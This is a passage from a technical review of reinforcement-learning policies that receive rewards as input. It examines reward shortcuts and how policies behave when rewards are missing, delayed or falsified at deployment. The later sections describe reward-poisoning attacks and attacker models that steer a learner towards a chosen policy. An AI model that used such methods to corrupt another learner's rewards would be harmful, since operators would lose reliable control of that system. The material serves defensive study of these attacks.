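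Random actions also helped. DQN could generalise even with the small store if it took random actions 10 per cent of the time, and PPO's performance on the ice no longer declined when the environment replaced 20 per cent of its actions with random ones. But random actions were not enough in Key2Door, a corridor where the agent has to fetch a key at one end before opening a door at the other. During training the agent always passes the key on its way, so being near the door indicates that it has the key, and random actions seldom bring it there without one. Suau and colleagues averaged their results over ten seeds, but they worked in small grid worlds and leave open how far the problem extends to realistic settings.

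They also checked that the PPO agent had stopped using the signal. At each location in the T-Maze, they gave the network the same remembered observations with the signal switched from green to purple, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal strongly influenced the agent's actions near the goals. By 100,000 steps it no longer did, but its influence at the start had grown. This swap is a good way to test reward inputs because it changes only one input, and changes it to a value the policy had already received as input.

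Suau and colleagues do not give their agents reward as an input, so applying their theory to reward is an inference. By their definitions, the lamp example is not a case of policy confounding, because every policy receives the same informative first reward. It becomes one if the agent instead begins by pressing one of two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 1 on green and 0 on red, and the right button gives 0.5 on either colour. A trained agent presses left on green and right on red, so it has only received 0.5 when the lamp was red. If it presses the right button on green by mistake, it receives 0.5, acts as if the lamp were red and goes the wrong way. The reward is correct, and nobody has withheld, delayed or tampered with it, but the agent misreads it because it has left its usual path.

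The two versions also need different remedies. In the button version, random actions during training would sometimes produce a reward of 0.5 under a green lamp, and the reward-led policy would then lose return. In the original version, random actions would not help, because the agent's actions never affect the first reward. Training would have to vary the shown reward.

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, proposes another remedy for the confounded kind. Many on-policy methods scale their updates by the advantage, which is the value of an action, $Q$, minus the average value of the situation, $V$. When the network sees only a representation $\Phi$ of the state, the advantage becomes

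$$A^\pi_\Phi(s,a) = \big(1 - P^\pi(s,a \mid \Phi(s))\big)\big(Q^\pi(s,a) - \tilde{Q}\big),$$

where $\tilde{Q}$ is the average value of the other state and action pairs that share the same representation. The more common a pair is under the current policy, the smaller its update, so the usual path dominates training less. In three simple environments, agents trained with plain action values failed away from their usual paths and agents trained with advantages did not.

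This is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiments, in which PPO failed even though it already uses an estimate of the advantage. Suau reports that batch size and how the advantages are normalised can significantly affect what the agent learns, which may explain the difference. The method works only if the rare situations occur in training, so it cannot help with the original lamp, where a reward of +1 never accompanies a red light.

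### Limits of the copycat analogy

A reward shortcut is much like the copycat problem in imitation learning, since in both cases the policy relies on a recent, easy-to-use number instead of information about its environment. But an on-policy agent trains on its own trajectories rather than someone else's, and this changes which shortcuts remain after training.

During behavioural cloning, a car that copies its last action when the light turns green gets only one prediction wrong, because the recording continues with the expert's action. A reinforcement learning agent with the same habit would stay stopped at the light and collect a poor return, so training would push it towards something better. Training tends to remove shortcuts that lower the return, but it can leave others in place. The reward-led lamp policy can persist because the reward is right in every training episode, so relying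 on it does not lower the return. Suau draws a related distinction between the work on imitation learning, which concerns correlations that the learner did not help to create, and reinforcement learning, where the learner helps to create its own.

*Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that language models can keep a shortcut that did no harm in training. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model that could search the web or run Python code. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual, where searching helps, and half were mathematical. Every factual question carried a meaningless tag that looked like a reference to a web index, so searching whenever the tag appeared would not have hurt performance in training. When the tag appeared on simple maths problems at test time, the search rate rose from 0.9 to 40.1 per cent, although accuracy barely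 changed (83.0 per cent with the tag and 84.4 without).

Yang and colleagues then added a penalty of 0.5 for each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary. With the penalty, the search rate on the tagged problems was 0.2 per cent. This fits the argument that a model stops using a shortcut once using it lowers the reward, though the penalty may also have taught the model not to search on maths problems at all.

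A shortcut can last if it loses the model little reward, but the model does not always learn it in the first place. Placing tags that suggested Python code on the maths questions caused little needless use of Python on factual ones. The model's accuracy on maths had stayed flat during training, and Yang and colleagues suggest that it never learned to use Python well enough to associate the tool with a cue. The meaning of the tag also mattered, since needless searching rose by at most 3.5 points when they put the code tags on factual questions instead.

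Training can also fail to correct a shortcut that lowers return. To correct it, the agent has to encounter situations where the shortcut fails and try a better action there. Suau and colleagues warn that policy confounding early in training may stop a policy from improving further. A loss of return in one episode in ten thousand also gives an algorithm very little signal to learn from.

The analogy is closer for some of the transformers that receive reward. Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer are imitation learners with rewards in their input, so their pretraining does not expose them to the consequences of their own mistakes. The usual copycat problem could therefore affect them directly, and a misleading use of reward could persist even if it would have substantially lowered an on-policy agent's return. These risks follow from how the models are trained, which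 does not establish that any particular model has the fault.

In deployment, the copycat's cue fails as soon as the policy takes over from the expert, but a reward-led policy can keep working as long as it sees true rewards and stays on familiar paths. It may even correct its own mistakes. If a car drifts off the road, its reward falls, and a sensible policy steers back. Without the reward, the policy loses that correction. The fault can therefore stay hidden through a long and successful deployment until the reward input changes.

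### Reward as a substitute for observation

Reward can be easier for a network to use than camera images. It is a single number, so there are no objects to recognise, and the designer has usually built it to reflect what matters for the task. *Reward as Observation* (Byrd, Blevins and colleagues, 2026) shows how well policies can perform when they receive only past rewards and past actions, without observing the road, the pole or their own position.

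In the simplest case, an agent moves along a line to reach a target, and its reward grows as it gets closer. If the agent moves left and the reward rises, the target is to the left. On a plane, one reward gives the distance to the target but not its direction, so the agent needs at least two exploratory moves to locate the target. This is like finding a radio transmitter from the strength of its signal at several places.

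Byrd and colleagues trained a recurrent network with PPO on three tasks. They added a term to the training objective, $(a_t - a_t^*)^2$, that pulled the network's action $a_t$ towards the action $a_t^*$ of an expert that could see the observations. This guidance helped a little on the simple tasks and much more in Car Racing, where leaving the track ends the episode and therefore the rewards. Relative to policies that saw the state, the reward-only policies reached 95 per cent of the performance on Pointmass (a moving point on a plane), 66 per cent on Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) and 70 per cent on Car Racing. The Cartpole figure is uncertain, because in a separate comparison in the same paper the reward-only policy scored 836 against 915 for the state-based one, or 91 per cent.

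One number contains less and less of what the agent needs as the state gains dimensions. For Pointmass with a fixed length of history, the results as a percentage of the optimum were:

| Dimensions | Sees the state | Sees only rewards and actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8 | 98.7 |
| 2 | 99.6 | 97.1 |
| 3 | 99.5 | 95.9 |
| 4 | 99.3 | 88.1 |
| 5 | 99.1 | 86.0 |
| 6 | 99.1 | 57.2 |

Byrd and colleagues explain the decline with a bound. If the agent can reconstruct the state from its rewards and actions to within an error $\epsilon$, and the value of a state changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then the loss of value is at most

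$$\frac{L\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. They expect $\epsilon$ to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions when the length of the history is fixed. The table is consistent with that but covers only six dimensions of one toy task.

The method also needs a dense reward, meaning one that varies informatively throughout the task. A reward that arrives only at the goal says nothing on the way there. The original Car Racing reward was too sparse, so Byrd and colleagues replaced it with

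$$r = e^{-d}\cos\theta,$$

where $d$ is the distance to the next waypoint and $\theta$ is the angle between the car's heading and the track. This amounts to a position sensor under another name. The same policy later steered a simulated robot through two scanned buildings without retraining, again with a reward calculated from the robot's position relative to recorded waypoints. The feat is less surprising once one considers what that reward contains, but it makes the risk easy to see. A policy that had both a camera and this reward could learn to steer by the reward and never learn to use the camera.

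Another of their experiments supports the idea that reward is the easier cue. They collected a limited set of 100,000 samples from an image-only version of Cartpole, then trained one network to estimate the five-number state from an image and another to estimate the reward, which is a single number. The state-based policy scored 189 with estimated states, no better than the 193 of a random policy. The reward-based policy scored 736 with estimated rewards.

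The results show that reward can be enough to control a simple system, and that it can be easier to estimate than the state. But none of the policies receives both the observations and the rewards, so the results do not show that a network given both would rely more on the rewards.

Byrd and colleagues also use the reward-led policy as the expert in DAgger, to train a student policy that drives from camera images in a three-dimensional version of Car Racing. The student reached near-optimal performance in 70,000 steps, much sooner than a policy that learned from scratch. The student has no reward input, so once training ends, missing or false rewards cannot directly affect it.

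### The missing experiment

To demonstrate a reward shortcut, someone would have to train a policy with both a reward input and observations that made that input unnecessary, then freeze the policy and withhold or alter the reward. Searches of the preprint server arXiv found no such experiment, though one may exist in databases that the searches did not cover.

Several experiments come close. Ni and colleagues provide the nearest match to a partly redundant reward, but their Walker-P comparison gives each policy the same inputs in training and testing. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) sets every reward in a transformer's context to zero and examines the model's internal representations. With true rewards, the representation of the rewarded location is sometimes farther from those of the other locations, but the comparison does not measure how this affects the return. In *Towards Causal Model-Based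 Policy Optimization* (2025), agents train with an extra input that has no effect on the reward, and the test fixes this input at zero. Standard agents had come to depend on it. This experiment has the right structure, but the extra input is not a past reward.

The gap may exist partly because designers who expect reward to be missing plan for it. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that when rewards are available in training but not at test time, many methods remove them from the adaptation process entirely. Such a policy cannot develop the shortcut, so researchers don't learn whether it would have done so if it had observed reward during adaptation.

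Walker-P would be a reasonable place to test for this shortcut. One could train a policy on positions, past actions and past rewards, freeze it, and then replace its reward inputs with rewards from other walking episodes, which would be plausible but not a reliable guide to the walker's current speed. One could then compare it with a policy trained from the start without reward inputs. If the frozen policy did much worse, it would have failed to use information about the walker's movement that the other policy had learned to use.

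## Reward missing or late at deployment

In training, a policy with a reward input receives a number after every action. In deployment, the numbers may stop because the equipment that measured success stayed in the laboratory or the person who gave the scores is no longer there. Unless the designer trained the policy to adapt without reward, the surrounding software has to supply a substitute value, and the policy's behaviour depends on which value it supplies.

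### Blank, zero and repeated rewards

When a reward doesn't arrive, the software can leave a blank to mark it as unknown, enter a zero, or repeat the last reward. In the earlier bandit, the arms pay 1 with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. After a policy receives a 1 from arm 1, its probability that arm 1 is better rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The reward channel then fails for two more pulls of arm 1. If the policy updates by Bayes' rule and treats every number it receives as a real reward, the three options lead to very different beliefs.

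| Shown after the next two pulls | Belief that arm 1 is better |
|---|---|
| Blanks that the policy treats as missing | 0.80 |
| Zeros | 0.20 |
| The last reward (1) repeated | 0.98 |

The arms themselves have not changed. The zeros lead the policy to abandon an arm that is probably the better one, while the repeats make the policy almost certain of that arm after a single payout. If the first pull had failed, the repeated rewards would also have been zeros.

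A zero is evidence of failure here because a failed pull gives a reward of 0, but it means something else in other tasks. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a shortest-path task on a graph, where the reward is 0 at the goal and −1 everywhere else. Zeros in that task are good evidence that the policy has reached the goal. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) simulates a robot that gets +1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for watering the floor. If a policy took these rewards as input, a 0 after watering would be something it had never encountered in training.

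Replacing a missing reward with the average reward is also unsafe. In the bandit, the average over the two arms is 0.5, but the policy has only ever received rewards of 0 and 1, so its response to 0.5 is arbitrary.

A network with an input for the last reward can't leave that input blank, because it needs some number there. The designer can add a second input that is 1 when the reward is real and 0 when it is missing, but the network learns what this flag means only if some rewards are missing in training. With a transformer, the designer can leave the reward out of the sequence, but this shifts the position of everything after it. So if a frozen policy always received its reward in training, anything used in place of a missing reward will either have a learned meaning or be unfamiliar to the policy.

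### What a reward ablation measures

The same difficulty affects experiments. To find out how much a model uses its rewards, researchers often remove or replace them and measure the change, a test called an ablation. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) shows that the result depends on how the rewards are removed or replaced.

Xie simulated participants who chose among four arms over 200 trials while the arms' average payouts drifted. A formula generated each choice by weighing the values learned from rewards against a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. At a reward weight of 1, only the learned values counted, apart from occasional random choices, and at a weight of 0, rewards played no part. Xie then trained a recurrent network, a small transformer and a 70-billion-parameter Llama language model to predict each choice from past choices and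 rewards. Because the formula was known, Xie could give it the same altered rewards as the models and calculate how much their predictions should have changed.

The main test gives the model another participant's rewards while keeping the original choices. If $h$ is the real history and $Dh$ is the history with the donor's rewards, the effect is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(a \mid Dh) + \log p(a \mid h)\right].$$

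This measures how much less probable the model finds the choice $a$ that the participant actually made. An increase of 0.69 means that the probability has halved. Xie also tried deleting the rewards from the sequence. With a reward weight of 1, the effects were:

| Change to the rewards | Recurrent network | Transformer | Llama | Generating formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant's rewards | 0.502 | 0.094 | 0.206 | 2.060 |
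| Rewards deleted | 0.470 | 0.220 | 0.152 | Not defined |

Deletion hurt the transformer more than twice as much as the donor's rewards did, but it hurt the other two models less. A donor's rewards have the usual format and a plausible range but are no longer connected to the participant's choices. Deleting the rewards also moves the choices to new positions, which produces a kind of sequence the network was not trained on. The formula has no result for deletion because its update rule needs a number.

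Participants with a reward weight of 0 provide the clearest sign that deletion does other damage. Rewards did not influence their choices, yet deleting the rewards still worsened the transformer's performance by 0.257. The altered sequence is a likelier cause than reliance on reward. Xie also had to discard a first set of deletion results for Llama because shortening the sequence had changed the model's probabilities for the first choice, before any reward could matter. Xie repeated the test with filler at the end to keep the length constant.

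Deleting rewards is the closer match to a deployment in which the reward field disappears, while substituting donor rewards is closer to one in which the policy receives plausible but false rewards. Retraining a model without rewards instead measures how well it can predict from the remaining inputs. When Xie retrained Llama on choices alone, its average error rose only from 0.392 to 0.475, against 1.386 for random guessing. Past choices evidently contain much useful information, perhaps because participants stay with arms that have rewarded them, though Xie did not establish how the networks use those choices.

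A small effect also does not show that rewards mattered little to whoever made the choices. Llama predicted the participants well, but its response to the donor's rewards was a tenth of the formula's. A simple learning rule with two fitted parameters predicted the choices worse than Llama did (an error of 0.556 against 0.392), yet its probabilities changed more like the formula's. In Xie's second task, a search for high payouts on a grid, Llama did better than the simple rule on both measures. Models such as Algorithm Distillation learn by predicting the actions of a reward-driven learner, but good predictions on the recordings do not guarantee that such a model will respond to new rewards as that learner would.

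Xie's models only predict participants' choices. Each prediction is based on the participant's recorded history, so a wrong prediction does not change the choices or rewards that follow. A policy that acted on the same mistake would pull a different arm and collect a different reward, so the figures above do not measure how much return a policy would lose if the reward were missing.

### The remaining-return target

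Some policies that do act receive a running figure calculated from their rewards instead of the rewards themselves. The Decision Transformer that Chen and colleagues introduced is the best-known example. It learns from recorded episodes. Before each state in a recording, the model receives the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards still to come,

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k,$$

and it learns to predict the action that came next. During training this sum is available because the recording is complete. In deployment the future rewards are unknown, so the operator chooses a starting target and the software subtracts each reward as it arrives:

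$$G_{t+1} = G_t - r_t.$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the desired return to a command. Unlike most commands, it stays correct only while the software knows the true reward. *A Minimalist Prompt for Zero-Shot Policy Learning* (2024) points out that the falling target also gives the policy a measure of how far it still has to go.

Suppose the target is 10 and the first three rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has then earned 6, so the target should be 4. If the policy doesn't receive those rewards, the target stays at 10.

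| What arrives | Target after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reward | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| No reward | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All but the second, sent one by one | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| All but the second, sent as running totals | 8 | 8 | 4 |

A policy with a target of 10 at this point acts as if it had earned nothing so far. If its training data includes episodes that began badly but earned 10 after the third step, the policy will tend to imitate them. Otherwise, the combination of state and target is new to it. The last two rows show that a single missing reward makes the target wrong for the rest of the episode unless the sender transmits running totals.

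For this kind of input, filling in a missing reward with 0 has the same effect as repeating the last target, because subtracting 0 leaves the target unchanged. Setting the target itself to 0, however, tells the policy to earn no further reward in a task with positive rewards.

A wrong target can matter a great deal. When Chen and colleagues varied the starting target, the model's returns were highly correlated with it on every task and matched it almost exactly on some. But the software kept updating the target normally in those tests, so they do not show what happens when the target stops being updated partway through an episode.

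### Dropped frames and DeFog

Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping*, come closer to that situation. They consider an agent under remote control, such as a drone with a poor radio link. At every step there is a fixed probability that the frame carrying the state $s_t$ and the total reward so far, $R_t$, fails to arrive. The policy then receives the last frame that did:

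$$\hat{s}_t = d_t\,\hat{s}_{t-1} + (1-d_t)\,s_t, \qquad \hat{R}_t = d_t\,\hat{R}_{t-1} + (1-d_t)\,R_t,$$

where $d_t$ is 1 for a dropped frame and 0 otherwise. The remaining return is the starting target minus $\hat{R}_t$. Since the sender keeps the running total, the target catches up as soon as a frame gets through. The policy always knows its own past actions.

Hu and colleagues tested drop rates from 0 to 90 per cent on three simulated robots, each with three sets of recordings of different quality, and on three Atari games. They averaged results over three training runs. On the robots, the ordinary Decision Transformer, trained without drops, had a return close to zero once more than 67 per cent of frames were dropped. They show its decline at other rates only as curves.

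The paper's method, DeFog, adds three things to the Decision Transformer, the first of which is random masking. During training, DeFog replaces randomly chosen frames in the recordings with the most recent frame before them, and regularly redraws the selection. For the robots, the training drop rate was between 50 and 90 per cent, depending on the recordings.

DeFog also supplies the number of steps $k_t$ since the last frame arrived, in the form of a learned vector called the drop-span embedding. The model's input for the remaining return $\hat{g}_t$ becomes

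$$u_t = \phi(\hat{g}_t) + \psi(k_t) + \omega(t),$$

where $\phi$ encodes the return, $\psi$ encodes the age of the frame, and $\omega$ encodes the step number in models that use it. The state gets the same addition. Finally, after 100,000 training steps, DeFog freezes most of the network and trains only the drop-span encoder and the part that outputs actions for another 20,000 steps. This finetuning uses the same recordings, with a drop rate at least as high as before.

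With all three additions, the policy trained on expert recordings of Walker2d lost almost no return even at a drop rate of 80 per cent. On the robots, DeFog did as well as the ordinary Decision Transformer when no frames were missing, so the heavy masking did not appear to hurt performance. On the Atari games, it outperformed the ordinary model and two other methods that learn from recordings. But on expert recordings of HalfCheetah, a method that had trained in the environment with random delays did better at the highest drop rates.

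Each component's contribution is less clear than the overall result. The nearest test of masking alone applied it to a different algorithm, TD3+BC, with half the frames hidden in training. This helped slightly on Walker2d and Hopper at high drop rates, but performance on HalfCheetah collapsed, and the results never came near DeFog's. The drop-span embedding seems to matter most. When Hu and colleagues replaced it with the old frame's step number, from which the frame's age can be calculated by subtraction, performance fell by a wide margin on four of the nine sets of robot recordings and by less on the other five. Removing the information altogether also reduced performance. Finetuning helped or made no difference on all nine sets, with the largest gains at high drop rates.

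Hu and colleagues also compared ways of filling the gaps. Repeating the last frame worked best. Filling with zero did slightly better than a learned placeholder, and both were only a little better than the ordinary Decision Transformer. They explain that the zero leaves the transformer with only the drop-span embedding, so it marks how long the gap has lasted and does not represent a reward of 0. Repetition probably did better because a robot's state a few steps ago resembles its state now. The same reasoning applies to a running total, but not to the individual payouts of a bandit.

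DeFog does not isolate the effect of missing reward, because the state and the running total disappear together. The results for TD3, another algorithm in the comparison, suggest that the missing states were the larger problem. A TD3 policy receives no reward input, yet its return was also close to zero at drop rates above 67 per cent.

The small error in the target supports this. The expert HalfCheetah recordings earn an average of 10,656 over 1,000 steps, or about 10.7 per step. At a drop rate of 90 per cent, the latest frame is nine steps old on average, so the remaining return is too high by about 96, less than 1 per cent of the starting target of 12,000. Even at the end of an episode, when about 1,300 of the target is left, the error is only about 7 per cent. The policy, meanwhile, acts on joint positions that are nine steps out of date, which is a long time for a running robot.

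A complete loss of reward would be much harsher, because the target would still be 12,000 at the end. It might also remove information the policy uses to track time. Hu and colleagues repeat an earlier suggestion that a model without a step number can infer the time from its remaining return. Measuring the effect of reward alone would require delivering every state and withholding only the running totals.

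### Rewards that count but are not shown

A policy can stop observing its reward while its task stays the same. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent stops receiving rewards, but the supervisor would still give the same scores if present.

Monitored Markov decision processes, or Mon-MDPs, describe this situation formally. The environment generates a true reward $r_t^E$ at every step. A second process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees it. The agent receives either $r_t^E$ or the symbol $\bot$, which stands for an unobservable reward. The monitor can also generate a reward of its own, $r_t^M$, such as the cost of asking for a measurement. The agent's objective is to maximise

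$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\left(r_t^E + r_t^M\right)\right],$$

which includes every true reward, seen or unseen. The basic theory assumes a truthful monitor, one that either shows the true reward or returns $\bot$. As Kazemipour and colleagues note, this rules out a monitor that always returns 0. The framework therefore keeps an unknown reward separate from a reward of zero from the start.

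In *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024), the agent starts near the left end of a corridor, with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. A button turns monitoring on, and the agent loses reward while it is on. Without monitoring, the agent still earns a coin's reward but does not see it. If the agent values later rewards highly enough, the best policy is to walk to the large coin and never touch the button.

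A common way to explore is to assume that anything untried is very good and correct the estimate afterwards. That strategy fails in this corridor. The agent gives both coins the same high value, so it goes to the nearer one on the left. It sees no reward there, so it cannot correct its estimate and goes left again next time. To find out that the right-hand coin is larger, it has to press the button, even though the best policy never presses it.

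This research mostly concerns learning. The rewards adjust the agent's estimates of how good each action is and do not enter a frozen policy as inputs. It is still useful here because it compares ways of handling the gaps. Mohammedalamen and Bowling let their plant-watering robot pay 0.2 on any step to see its reward, and tried three treatments of the rewards it did not see:

| Treatment of unseen rewards | What the robot learned |
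|---|---|
| Count them as 0 | To pay for monitoring all the time |
| Leave those steps out of the training | To pay for monitoring when watering |
| Fill them in with a learned estimate | To water the plants and stop paying |

The reward values explain part of the first result. Watering a dry plant earns 1, but this counts as 0 if the robot does not look. Looking deducts 0.2, so watering while looking earns 0.8. Looking therefore appears to raise the reward from 0 to 0.8, although the true reward without looking is 1. This does not explain why the robot also looked on steps when it was not watering.

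The learned estimate comes from a reward model, a network that predicts the reward from the state and the action and is trained only on steps where the true reward was visible. In another experiment, the robot could see its rewards only in the left half of the room. The reward model generalized, and the robot earned nearly as much in the right half. In principle, no algorithm can be sure of the best policy there, because the visible rewards don't rule out that watering is harmful on the right. The model succeeded because plants on both sides looked alike and followed the same rules.

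The robot failed when the unmonitored half had different rules. Mohammedalamen and Bowling added cacti to that half, with a penalty of 1 for watering them. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, although the two looked different in its input. It never saw a penalty, so nothing in its experience corrected the mistake.

In a further test, cacti grew in both halves, and the unmonitored half also contained unfamiliar plants. The robot watered one kind of unfamiliar plant 4.01 times per episode, more than the 3.28 times it watered ordinary plants in the monitored half. The first figure is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.81 to 8.02. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that the robot treated this plant as the opposite of a cactus because its code was the exact inverse of the cactus's.

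To make the robot more careful, researchers trained 500 reward models from different starting weights. The models' predictions match where they have data and may differ elsewhere. To train the most cautious policy, the researchers repeatedly drew ten of the models and used whichever gave the policy the worst result. This policy watered the same unfamiliar plant about a fifth as often as before, and ordinary plants 16 to 29 per cent more often.

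Kazemipour and colleagues are even more cautious and assume that any reward the agent can never observe has the lowest possible value. In their example, one path leads to gold, another to a snake, and a third to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. If the agent can never see what the third path yields, it takes the gold. This guarantees the best result in the worst case, but the agent misses the treasure if it was there.

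A reward model could also fill in the missing input of a frozen policy, but this would help only when the reward can be inferred from the policy's observations and actions. In the lamp example, a model that observes the lamp can reconstruct the missing reward, so even the reward-led policy would work again. In a bandit, the model cannot determine whether a particular pull was rewarded. Its estimates come from observations and actions that the policy already has, so they add no evidence about which arm is better.

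### Late rewards

A delayed reward, which reaches the policy only after it has acted again, is different from a sparse one. In Key-to-Door, a task Chen and colleagues use, the agent passes through three rooms and gets a reward at the door in the last one only if it picked up the key in the first. This reward is rare and depends on a much earlier action, but it arrives as soon as the environment generates it. Parisi and colleagues similarly distinguish sparse rewards from unobservable ones, since a task can give informative rewards at every step and still hide the few that matter most.

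While a reward is delayed, the policy's input has to contain a blank, a zero or an old value in its place. When the reward arrives, it appears next to the wrong action, so a policy that has pressed button A and then button B attributes A's reward to B.

Late rewards do more damage the more often the policy changes its action during the delay. This is why they reduced the bandit policy that switches after every failure to chance performance. A policy that is still exploring changes its action often, so it is likely to misattribute rewards when it depends on them most.

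The Decision Transformer is less exposed to this problem, because its target depends on the total earned and not on which action earned it. With a delay of $D$ steps, the target is too high by the rewards still on their way:

$$G_t^{\text{shown}} - G_t = \sum_{i=t-D}^{t-1} r_i.$$

If the rewards are steady, this error stays roughly constant. But the drops in the target still won't line up with the actions in the model's context, so some misattribution remains possible.

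Chen and colleagues report an experiment that appears to test delay directly. They changed three sets of Hopper recordings so that the agent received no reward until the last step of an episode, when it received the whole return. In the scores below, 100 is an expert's performance. CQL is a conventional method that learns the value of each action from rewards.

| Recordings | Decision Transformer, normal rewards | Decision Transformer, all at the end | CQL, normal rewards | CQL, all at the end |
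|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert | 107.6 | 107.3 | 111.0 | 9.0 |
| Medium | 67.6 | 60.7 | 58.0 | 5.2 |
| Medium, replayed from training | 82.7 | 78.5 | 48.6 | 2.0 |

According to the paper, rewards were also delayed in the training data. The Decision Transformer was therefore given a target that stayed at the full return until the last step in both training and testing. The result shows that it can learn from rewards that come only at the end, but not that a model trained on immediate rewards would still perform well if they were delayed.

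In this experiment, the model with the constant target did nearly as well on Hopper as the one whose target fell after every reward, so the step-by-step updates were mostly unnecessary there. If a model trained with those updates failed when they stopped, it would have learned to depend on something it could mostly have done without. Chen and colleagues did not test whether stopping the updates causes such a failure.

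In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays*, Karamzade, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested delays that differed from those in training, but they delayed observations rather than a reward input. Each observation has a time stamp, which their agent, DA-Dreamer, uses to put late observations back in order before re-estimating the present state with a learned model of the environment. They trained the agent on delays of 0 to 20 steps. It did much better when the test delays were 0 to 10 steps and stayed stable when they were 10 to 20. A version that treated the late observations as one undifferentiated input got sharply worse with the longer delays.

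When DA-Dreamer was trained without any delay and then deployed with delays of 0 to 10 steps, it earned 2,642 on HalfCheetah, compared with 4,985 after training with the delay. Across the six tasks, it did worse on three, about the same on two and better on one. Even this agent was equipped to handle delays, since it still had the time stamps and the procedure for using them.

Repeating the latest available observation and acting on it as if it were current worked only for short delays. In a task where a robot arm presses a button, this method succeeded in 99 per cent of episodes with delays of up to 5 steps but in only 12 per cent with delays of about 20 steps. DA-Dreamer succeeded in about 90 per cent in both cases.

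None of these studies trains a policy with reward inputs that arrive on time and then delays only those inputs at deployment, so none directly tests an unexpected reward delay. The results of Karamzade and colleagues are a poor substitute, because a late camera image still shows where the robot was a moment ago, which is often close to where it is now. A late reward can be paired with the wrong action and steer the policy towards the opposite of the right choice. Without a time stamp, the policy may have no way to tell that the reward is late.

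## False rewards at deployment

A false reward can give a policy evidence for the wrong action, whereas a missing or late reward leaves it with too little evidence. During training, false rewards can harm even a policy that doesn't receive reward as input, because they change its weights. During deployment, they can directly affect only a policy that does receive reward as input.

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, study tampering during training. Their attacker picks a target policy $\pi_\dagger$ and makes the smallest change to the true rewards $\bar{R}$ that puts this policy ahead of every other deterministic policy $\pi$ by a margin $\delta$:

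$$\min_R \|R-\bar{R}\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \rho_R(\pi_\dagger) \ge \rho_R(\pi) + \delta,$$

where $\rho_R(\pi)$ is the score of $\pi$ under the rewards $R$. An undefended agent that trains on the altered rewards adopts the attacker's policy and keeps it after the attacker has gone. The defence relies on the attacker changing as little as possible, since only some true rewards could then have led to the altered ones. The defended agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case score over these candidates. In an example with four states, it scored 0.03 under the true rewards, which was better than the attacker's policy but well below the 0.34 of the best policy.

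Tampering with rewards at deployment does not change the policy's weights. An operator can restore the policy's original behaviour by clearing the false rewards from its memory, but this does not recover the reward already lost. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) notes that earlier research concentrated on attacks during training, probably because the policies in that research did not use reward at test time.

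### Noise, inversion and deliberate attack

The damage depends on how the false rewards relate to the true ones. In the earlier bandit, whose arms pay 1 with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the policy repeats an arm after a 1 and switches after a 0. Suppose random noise flips each shown reward with probability $p$. The next pull is then of the good arm with probability $0.8 - 0.6p$, and the mean true reward is

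$$m = 0.68 - 0.36p.$$

Flipping one reward in ten lowers the mean only to 0.644. Flipping half of them makes the rewards uninformative and lowers the mean to 0.50. Flipping all of them lowers it to 0.32, the same as in the inverted bandit.

Complete inversion does the most harm to this policy, even though a learner that knew about the inversion could recover every true reward by reversing the shown one. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove that a learner cannot discover the inversion without some assumption about the corruption. For any environment with true rewards between 0 and 1 and any rule that turns true rewards into shown ones, there is a second environment in which each true reward $r$ is replaced with $1-r$ and a different rule produces the same shown rewards. A policy cannot tell the two environments apart, so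 it acts identically in both. Its two true returns always add up to the number of steps, so a higher return in one environment means a lower return in the other.

A policy's regret is the true reward it loses compared with the best policy for the environment. If every kind of corruption is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The policies in the proof take observed rewards as input, so the result also covers policies with frozen weights.

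Unlike random frame loss, an attacker can choose which false values to show. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) distinguishes attackers by what they know and control. An oblivious attacker decides on its false values in advance. A prescient attacker knows every true reward, past and future, and which ones it will be able to replace. A malicious attacker can also make particular rewards, such as the highest, more likely to be replaced. When the goal is to find the arm with the highest median reward, the prescient attacker is no harder to overcome than the oblivious one, and the malicious attacker is worse by at most a factor of about two.

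### When no learner can find the best action

Both bandit studies use the contamination model, which Huber introduced in statistics in 1964. At each step the policy receives

$$\tilde{r}_t = \begin{cases} r_t^\dagger & \text{with probability } \varepsilon,\\ r_t & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $r_t$ is the true reward and $r_t^\dagger$ is the attacker's.

Suppose two arms have true means of 0.8 and 0.6, and an attacker lowers 40 per cent of the better arm's rewards by $x$. That arm then appears to average $0.8 - 0.4x$, which is below 0.6 whenever $x$ exceeds 0.5. With $x = 1$, it appears to average 0.4. A policy that compares averages will settle on the other arm and lose an average of 0.2 per pull. Further pulls will only increase the statistical confidence in that wrong choice.

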